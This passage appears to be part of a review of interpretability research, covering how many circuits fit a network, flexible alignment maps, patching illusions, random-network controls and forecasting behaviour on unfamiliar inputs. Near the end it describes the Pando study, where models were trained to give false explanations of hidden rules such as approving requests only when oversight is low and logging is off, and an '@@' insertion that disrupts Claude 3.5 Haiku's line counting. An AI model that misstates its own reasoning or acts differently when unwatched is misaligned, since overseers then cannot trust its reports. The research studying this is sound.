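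These totals exaggerate how many substantially different explanations there are. In another XOR network, for which Méloux and colleagues list detailed results, some readings differ only in whether a neuron computes "*P* or *Q*" or just "*P*", where *P* means that the inputs are not both 1 and *Q* means that neither is 1. The two gates agree on every ordinary run because *Q* is never true without *P*. In the same network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange test. Two of these, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. Even so, the location of one intermediate value remains ambiguous, because either of two neurons could hold it.

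The median number of explanations also rose with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, it went from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

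Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This is some evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, but only for the circuit test, and these networks are still tiny compared with language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

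Two circuits that match on the tested inputs may disagree on new ones, and someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour then has to know which circuit to trust. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that uniqueness doesn't matter if every surviving explanation is useful. They compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only for explanations that agree on every input.

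### The non-linear representation dilemma

Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable of an algorithm to whole neurons. For variables spread over many neurons, researchers use distributed alignment search. They train an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. During training, they swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. They adjust the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

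The usual map is linear, essentially a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
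- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation exists that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input has its own activations, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from them, and so compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. If every output is reachable, the map can also convert a swapped value into an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map then works like a lookup table, so a perfect match gives no information about how the network computes.

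Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable, though the third can fail in some language models. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but it might be impossible to learn one from a limited number of examples, so they tried to train some maps.

The first task was to decide whether two comparisons have the same result, (*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄). In a trained three-layer network, linear maps located the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, so whether a researcher concludes that the network has finished using these comparisons by the third layer would depend on the type of map. Complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing gives 50%. For an algorithm that simply copies the first input, however, accuracy stayed around 50%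 with all types of map, probably because even the non-linear maps were too small.

Sutter and colleagues then tested indirect-object sentences on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which cannot do the task. In these cases, the map must have supplied much of the computation attributed to the model.

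### What could justify a simpler map?

Allowing only linear maps makes the test informative again, because a linear map can fail. The 410-million-weight Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every step, including before training.

This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't show that models encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition, and they cite studies that found some concepts encoded non-linearly. In their own experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. A researcher who assumes linear encoding to find a variable also can't use the result as independent evidence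 that the encoding is linear.

With a restricted map, the test checks two hypotheses at once, one about the algorithm and one about how the network encodes the algorithm's variables. If the test fails, either hypothesis could be wrong. Researchers had a similar argument over probes, where a complex classifier may learn a property that the model never uses, and they never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

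Testing on unfamiliar data can help rule out some of the conflicting explanations. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that has only memorised how to produce the right answers should fail such a test, while one that has located a variable the model uses should be more likely to pass. However, the test data must differ from the training data in the relevant way. The same kind of map did well on new sentences that reused familiar names.

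### A patch that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that linear methods can mislead. A patch that replaces only the part of an activation lying in a chosen direction or subspace can change the output exactly as if it had changed a feature, even though the model doesn't normally use that subspace to carry the feature. The patch does this by activating a dormant parallel pathway.

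A small invented network shows how this can happen. On an input *x*, its three activations (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Because *h*₂ is dormant (always 0), the output equals *x* and depends only on *h*₃. The first activation, *h*₁, also contains *x* but doesn't affect the output.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights the first two activations equally. The base input is 1, with activations (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with activations (5, 0, 5). The patch raises each of the first two activations by 2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The patch never changed *h*₃, the activation the network actually uses, but the matching output makes it look as if the researcher has found where the network stores *x*.

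Patching the activations one at a time would expose the mistake. Replacing *h*₁ changes nothing, neither does replacing *h*₂, which is 0 in both runs, and replacing *h*₃ has the full effect. The mistake also matters for prediction. If an unfamiliar input produced the activations (1, 0, 4), the network would output 4, but a researcher monitoring the patched direction would still infer that *x* is 1.

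Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed with this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on the definition may reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argued that explanations found by distributed alignment search remain useful for prediction and manipulation.

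The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Makelov and colleagues don't consider subspace patching inherently unsuitable for interpretability, and Wu and colleagues credit their examples with advancing the field. A direction that works through a dormant pathway can still be a good way to change behaviour, but a researcher needs more evidence than a successful patch to claim that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

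### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

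A network with random weights is such a system, and many methods fail on it. The paper collects cases from earlier work, including image explanations that still looked plausible after researchers randomised the weights, and apparently meaningful features that sparse autoencoders found in untrained transformers. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to re-express activations using a few active features at a time.

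The proposed remedy begins with a comparison. The researcher computes a score *T* for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this high if the trained network were no different from the random ones, is estimated as

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

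If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper reports three such tests, each with 100 randomised networks. In the first, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. In the second, probes read parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The initial representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained and randomised networks differed clearly by the end of the model.

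A word's part of speech can often be predicted from the word itself, and this information remains after a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore do better than guessing by using information that was already in the model's input. The comparison with random networks isolates what training added, so these results don't show that most of BERT's layers lack information about parts of speech.

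Beating a random network is still a low bar, as the paper says. In the example with two routes, the circuit {*A*} could beat any number of random networks and remain tied with {*B*}. The larger proposal is to treat an explanation *e* as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions *q* about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure an error *D*. The explanation's expected error is then

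*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*).

If even the best allowed explanation has a high *L*, the allowed kinds of explanation are inadequate. If several tie for the lowest *L*, the researcher should report all of them. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − *L* when the questions are the swaps. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but the scheme makes that choice visible.

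### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, before choosing a method. Evidence can then fall short because it comes from too low a level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, or because it comes from the right level but fits several explanations equally well. They compare the second case to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

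The table applies their argument to four common results.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses this information | Interventions on the information |
| Patching a set of heads changes the answer | These heads can change the answer on the tested prompts | Whether they are necessary, or the only route | Ablation, and a search for other routes |
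| Adding a direction makes refusal more likely | The direction gives some control over refusal | Whether the model has a variable for refusal there | Transfer to other inputs, and few side effects |
| A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well | The activations have a sparse description | Whether another, equally good description exists | Data in which the concepts vary separately |

If sentiment and topic always change together in the training data, no method can determine from that data alone which feature represents which. Joshi and colleagues point to mathematical results showing that certain methods recover concepts uniquely, except for their order and scale, if the data contain enough independent variation. Whether real text meets this condition is an empirical question.

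Joshi and colleagues also respond to researchers who would rather judge interpretability by its success on practical tasks. They argue that success on a test task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail in use. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the inputs changed. The argument is sound, but it doesn't mean every application needs a unique explanation. They suggest that steering may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a piece of knowledge requires separating individual variables within it.

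### Tests that separate rival explanations

A random-network control should match the claim being tested. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained checkpoint, each of which tests something narrower. Several of these controls need no more than one pass through the model, so a model's size is not a good reason to omit them. For distributed alignment search, researchers should train a new map on the random network with the same flexibility and amount of data. If the new map scores as well as the original, the original score is not evidence about what the model learned.

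Researchers also need to test rival hypotheses on interventions for which the hypotheses predict different outcomes. Swaps for which they predict the same outcome, like the first swap in the addition example, can't distinguish them, however many are run. It helps to look for rivals deliberately, for instance by rerunning a circuit search with its first result excluded.

Held-out interventions serve as a test set. If a researcher fits a map or selects a circuit using some swaps, the reported accuracy should come from different swaps, preferably with new names, new sentence structures, or combinations of variables not used in the fitting. Sutter and colleagues' test with new names shows how much testing on held-out swaps can change the result.

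Finally, researchers should report how uncertain an estimate is. If 90 of 100 swaps match the algorithm, the accuracy is 0.90, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.84 to 0.96. Researchers can often compute such intervals by resampling activations they have already saved. This interval accounts only for which swaps were sampled. Repeating the search with different random seeds, prompts and ablation methods shows whether it returns the same explanation each time. If it returns several that fit equally well, the choice between them is also uncertain.

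## Can a model's internals predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs?

In several experiments, a model's internals predicted its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, also called out-of-distribution inputs. The tasks were narrow, though, and information from outside the model sometimes predicted the behaviour just as well. Two studies from 2025 tested such predictions most directly, and they reached different conclusions about whether a good predictor has to be something the model uses to produce its behaviour.

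### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether variables that drive a model's answers on familiar prompts also reveal when its answers to unfamiliar prompts are wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights, and gave it five tasks:

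- Indirect objects: name the person whom a sentence mentions only once, as in the GPT-2 circuit.
- PriceTag: say whether an item's price lies between two bounds.
- RAVEL: name the country a city belongs to.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP: obey an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter when a user asks which book a passage comes from.

For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. For example, replacing common American names with the names of Chinese poets lowered accuracy at identifying indirect objects from 98% to 83%.

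They compared methods by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each method gives every answer a score, and AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC-ROC measures only the ranking, a user would still have to choose the score below which to reject an answer.

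The baselines used no knowledge of the mechanism. One was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. The others were probes that Huang and colleagues trained to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, using activations such as those at the last token of the prompt.

Their own two methods start from an algorithm earlier researchers had proposed for the task. They located the algorithm's variables with distributed alignment search, which uses interchange interventions. For indirect objects, the important variable is whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence.

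**Counterfactual simulation** tests whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt came through this variable:

1. The model processes the unfamiliar prompt. Suppose it answers with the first name.
2. The researchers save the activations that hold the position.
3. They insert these activations into a run on a familiar sentence that the model normally gets right, and check whether it now answers with the first name in that sentence.
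4. They repeat this with other familiar sentences.

The score is

(number of familiar runs that give the expected answer) / (number of familiar runs).

A score near 1 means the position variable produces the same choice in any sentence. A low score suggests that something else in the unfamiliar prompt influenced the answer, so the method predicts that the answer is wrong. This assumes that a model will usually make a mistake when it departs from its normal successful mechanism. The method could miss an error if the model computed the wrong position and then used it in the normal way.

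**Value probing** takes less computation. The researchers train a classifier on familiar runs to predict the variable's value from the model's activations. On an unfamiliar prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the variable has a clear value and the answer is probably right, but if it gives "first" 0.55 and "second" 0.45, the answer is suspect.

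Several methods did well on familiar prompts, but their performance differed more when the prompts changed. The table gives one change per task, with the AUC-ROC on familiar prompts before the arrow and on changed prompts after it. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, it shows the best version in each setting.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
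|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| PriceTag, different currency symbol | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| RAVEL, different example cities | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased question | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

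Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, including these five, and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier baselines. Value probing was less consistent, reaching 0.870 when the PriceTag prompts contained typing errors but only 0.611 with the Chinese names.

Counterfactual simulation also kept predicting well as the changes became more severe. Huang and colleagues took all the example cities in the RAVEL prompt from a single country. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. Between these two cases, the predictive performance of one version of the confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

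Besides using causal variables, this method differs from the baselines in running the model many times for each answer. The probes are a fairer test of whether causal role matters, because Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe in different places in the model. Across the six changes to the indirect-object, PriceTag and RAVEL tasks, probes on the causal variables beat probes at the last prompt token every time, by about 0.11 on average. In the other two tasks, the causal variable is itself at the last prompt token, so there is hardly any difference to measure.

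Some variables represented in early layers had strong causal effects on the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be correct on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### What researchers must already know

Huang and colleagues needed to start with a proposed algorithm for the task and a set of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. They trained the search for each of the algorithm's variables on 10,000 pairs of such prompts. Distributed alignment search also assumes that the model encodes the variables linearly. The more accurate version of counterfactual simulation requires a rule for reading the answer out of the model's text.

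For the indirect-object task, they allow the expected position to be inferred from either the prompt or the model's answer. Someone who can infer it from the prompt already knows the right name and doesn't need a prediction. The method is more useful when the position is inferred from the model's answer, as in the steps above.

Partial knowledge of how a model works can still help predict its behaviour. MMLU covers subjects as different as algebra and international law, and nobody has a full account of how Llama answers questions on both. The researchers therefore used only what the questions have in common, that the model has to select one of several options. Counterfactual simulation was no better than confidence on familiar questions (0.785 against 0.810), but it was somewhat better when the researchers added a misleading option.

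The method also needs the model's activations and answer for each unfamiliar prompt. It can flag a probable error without an answer key, but a developer can't use it to predict which kinds of prompt will cause errors.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

A forecast from familiar inputs alone is harder, because the researcher never sees the model process the new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted this with 270 small transformers. They trained each model to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false, using data that fit two different rules:

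- The counting rule says that a string is true if it has equally many opening and closing brackets.
- The nesting rule adds that, reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones.

The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so it is true by the counting rule. But its first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so it is false by the nesting rule. The models never saw a string like this in training, because every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, and counted "false" as the right answer.

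The models' answers varied widely. Of the 270 models, 66 classified every test string as true, as the counting rule requires, while 28 classified at least 90% of them as false. Only three followed the nesting rule perfectly. The models differed in their number of layers, number of attention heads, random seed and amount of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The number of layers mattered a great deal, as no one-layer model learned the nesting rule and two-layer models favoured it most.

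Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed neither rule on the test strings. They output "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" otherwise, so they would label "())(" true and "))((" false. This shortcut would mislabel about half of the false strings in the training data, so the models cannot have relied on it there.

Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut came from a vestigial circuit, which the model needed early in training and later learned to suppress on familiar data. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had for a time matched the shortcut's accuracy on the test strings. This is suggestive, but the researchers could check the answers to individual strings at only five checkpoints. If they are right, a circuit with no visible effect on familiar inputs can still determine what a model does on new ones.

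### The attention patterns that gave the forecast

To predict each model's rule, Li and colleagues measured how much each attention head attended to every bracket from the final position of each familiar string, where the model gives its label. They called a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation. Some heads gave every violation more attention than the other brackets, or gave every violation less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

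They predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those they flagged followed the rule on most of the test strings. They flagged 68% of the models that followed it.

They also tested predictions on models held out from the fitting. Here AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model scores higher than a randomly chosen model of another kind.

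| Information used | Random held-out models | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models were available for comparison, the training settings alone gave the best forecast. The settings became almost useless when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the fitting data, and the internal measurements then predicted much better. The attention statistics did not use the definition of a violation, so the forecast doesn't depend on interpreting the heads correctly.

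Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. On familiar sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. But with "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

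The sign was a head in the first three layers that placed more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. About 76% of those used the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences, and models with the head made up 85% of all models that used the rule. These figures imply that roughly two thirds of the 79 models used the rule, so finding the head raises the probability that a model uses it only modestly, from about two thirds to 76%. The AUC-ROC on held-out models was 0.76.

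### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads were responsible for the nesting rule. To remove any pattern in the heads' attention, they made every head in a bracket model attend equally to all earlier positions, then measured how the model's labels changed.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string's last bracket is a violation, and to non-violations if it is not. In "())(", the last bracket is not a violation, so such a head attends to the first, second and fourth brackets. Models with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule *more* after the ablation. These heads were correlated with nesting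 about as strongly as violation-detecting heads were, even though they made models follow the rule less. Ablating heads one at a time, or replacing their attention with its average, gave the same pattern.

The surprising result applies less directly to the forecast than it first seems to, because this comparison groups heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecast used their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types.

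In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule in this test. Li and colleagues regard the bracket models as proof that predictive heads can suppress a rule, but don't claim that this is typical.

Removing the attention patterns in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data.

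### Does prediction require a faithful explanation?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The bracket study by Li and colleagues seems to contradict this, but the two teams were predicting different things. It makes sense that a feature's causal role matters for predicting a single answer. A new currency symbol can disturb a feature that has no effect on the answer, and a probe on that feature will then mislead. Li and colleagues compared whole models with one another. A head that does nothing to apply a rule can still indicate what kind of model it belongs to, if the same training tends to produce both the head and the rule. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers.

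The two studies also used different causal tests. Huang and colleagues swapped a variable's value between runs, which tests sufficiency, while Li and colleagues removed attention patterns, which tests necessity. A redundant component can pass a swap test but seem unimportant when it is removed. The predictive heads in the question-forming models might therefore have passed a swap test, but Li and colleagues report only ablations.

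These differences explain much of the conflict, but researchers still disagree about what an explanation is for. Li and colleagues connect this to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the things a successful theory describes, such as quarks, exist, while instrumentalists hold that a theory's purpose is to predict observations. For a realist, an explanation of a network should identify the mechanism it runs. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view, so they count "this model represents nesting" as a good description if it lets a researcher predict the model's labels.

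A realist can reply that something must make the predictor work, and that without knowing what it is, nobody can tell when the predictor will stop working. AUC-ROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for models with unseen training settings, which gives this reply some support. The instrumentalist can answer that causal findings also fail to carry over to new data, as the weak correlation between the two ablation effects shows.

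To decide which models to test more thoroughly, a developer can use a head that merely accompanies the nesting rule. But trying to strengthen the rule by amplifying sign-matching heads would probably weaken it. The correlational approach also requires many comparable models whose behaviour is already known, which a company with one large model does not have.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to test competing explanations of a model. In its hypothetical example, a translation model is trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit every familiar sentence, but they predict different behaviour on a sentence about a female doctor, so testing the model on that sentence can show which is right.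 The paper also rates common methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and it rates attention patterns as failing on all three. However, attention patterns did predict behaviour in the work by Li and colleagues, at least in two artificial settings.

### A failure predicted in a production model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a mechanism to find a specific weakness in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one, which provides the starting point for the character count.

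The researchers found that these heads also sometimes attend to "@@", a separator in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. In a git diff, it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. The researchers suspected that "@@" could disrupt the count in ordinary prose, so they inserted it into a passage without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

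To see whether any odd insertion would do the same, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs, mainly ones associated with code or separators, were much more disruptive. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to change the prediction more, as the explanation implies. The illusion also worked when they asked the model directly which of two texts was longer.

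This prediction about unfamiliar input was made before the test, and few tests of random insertions would have included "@@". But it covers only one weakness in one well-studied behaviour. The correlation across the 180 pairs supports the proposed cause. A stronger test would restore the heads' normal attention while leaving "@@" in the text, and check whether the line break returned.

The description of the counting mechanism may hold only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested how well a helix, a spiral curve through activation space, describes a language model's representation of the character count. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range was extended to 300. It therefore provides little support for forecasts about very long lines.

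### Comparison with what is visible from outside

Anyone who suspected that a bracket model might be counting could have tested this much more simply, by giving it "())(" and reading the answer. Internals are more useful when nobody has thought of the revealing input, or when testing it would be expensive or dangerous. To show that internals improve prediction, researchers have to compare forecasts that use them with a good forecast that uses only inputs and outputs.

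*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with features of the visible text, using models that write conclusions from given premises. Probes on the activations seemed to predict whether a conclusion was correct, but ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted it better. For a model with 4 billion weights, and with correctness judged strictly, the visible features had an AUC-ROC of 0.947 and the probes 0.818. The models usually failed by writing fragments, which any reader could see. For predictions made before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises, beat every probe when tested on different data. The paper concludes that when the visible text would have been enough to make the prediction, a probe's success is not evidence that the activations contain anything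 useful, though it doesn't rule this out.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. For example, a rule might approve a request only if oversight is low and logging is off. To control how much could be learned about a model without examining its internals, they trained some models to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. Another language model was then given ten of a model's decisions, inferred the rule, and predicted the remaining decisions. In some trials it also received the output of one interpretability tool.

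They proved a limit on how much such a tool can help. If *I* is the information that the tool's output provides about the decision, beyond what the predictor already has from the examples, the explanation and the new input, then

gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2).

If *I* is 0.02 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the tool's output adds no information, the gain is zero.

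When the models' explanations of their own decisions were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanations were false or missing, only gradient-based tools, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision, reliably helped. They raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that most tools mainly showed which facts the prompt contained and revealed little about which ones decided the answer. The new cases resembled the examples, so the study tested prediction on unseen inputs more than on unfamiliar kinds of input. The result is still discouraging for circuit tracing, because the rules were simple and the researchers had planted them.

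Evidence from inputs that do differ systematically is mixed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for a model's uncertainty worked well on familiar data but largely failed elsewhere. On tasks with long answers, probes trained with one automatic measure of correctness did little better than chance on unfamiliar data. They could look substantially more robust when a language model judged correctness in both training and testing, so a probe's apparent success or failure can come partly from its labels.

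Internals helped *Tri-Info* (2026) predict when robot-control models would fail on unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, the version using signals computed from the model's activations scored 0.865, while the version using signals from the robot's movements and joint positions scored 0.794. On familiar tasks, the internal signals were no better than the external ones, and all versions scored between 0.876 and 0.897. Increasing the number of internal signals from three to eight barely changed the score on familiar tasks but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.74 on unfamiliar ones, because the extra signals had fitted patterns that did not carry over.

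## How do mechanisms form during training?

Most methods for explaining a model examine it after training. Some researchers argue this isn't enough, because a trained network can contain structures that have lost their original function or never had one.

### The argument from training history

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) compares methods that look only at a model's final state to accounts of animals that leave out evolution. A structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, it may be a side effect of training with no influence on behaviour, or it may exist only because another structure formed earlier. The final weights may not show which explanation is correct.

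*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, involving neurons that activate mainly for one output class, such as pictures of dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that these neurons damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) later showed that they are a remnant of early training. They had seemed a promising place to start interpreting networks because each had an obvious meaning, but explaining a network by listing what they respond to would have meant describing this remnant. The shortcut in the bracket models may also be a remnant, and it determined how some of those models labelled unfamiliar strings.

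Saphra's team trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. Training might have trapped the models in separate regions of weight space, or the models in one cluster might have been learning more slowly and would eventually join the other cluster. The team examined earlier checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on. This supported the first explanation, although some models did move to the better cluster.

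One objection is that researchers don't need this history to find out what a component does now. If ablating a head destroys a behaviour and restoring the head brings it back, the head contributes to that behaviour at this checkpoint, however it formed. Saphra concedes much of this. People knew that hearts pump blood long before Darwin, and she accepts that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of training. Similarly, researchers knew that the class-selective neurons were harmful two years before anyone explained their origin.

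Tests on a finished model can show what a component does in one particular set of weights. They don't explain why the model has the component, or whether it would appear in another training run and survive further training. They also cover only the interventions that researchers think to try, and a model's training history can suggest others, such as tests for mechanisms left over from earlier in training. Biderman and colleagues want a theory that lets developers predict a model's properties from its training setup, which a description of the finished model cannot provide on its own.

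### How induction heads form

Researchers have probably studied the formation of induction heads more than that of any other mechanism in language models. In the sequence A B C A B ?, a previous-token head marks the position of C as "preceded by B", and the induction head uses this mark to find C and copy it. This takes two layers in an ordinary transformer, because where a head attends depends on comparing the information at two positions, and the position of C contains nothing about B until a head in an earlier layer puts it there.

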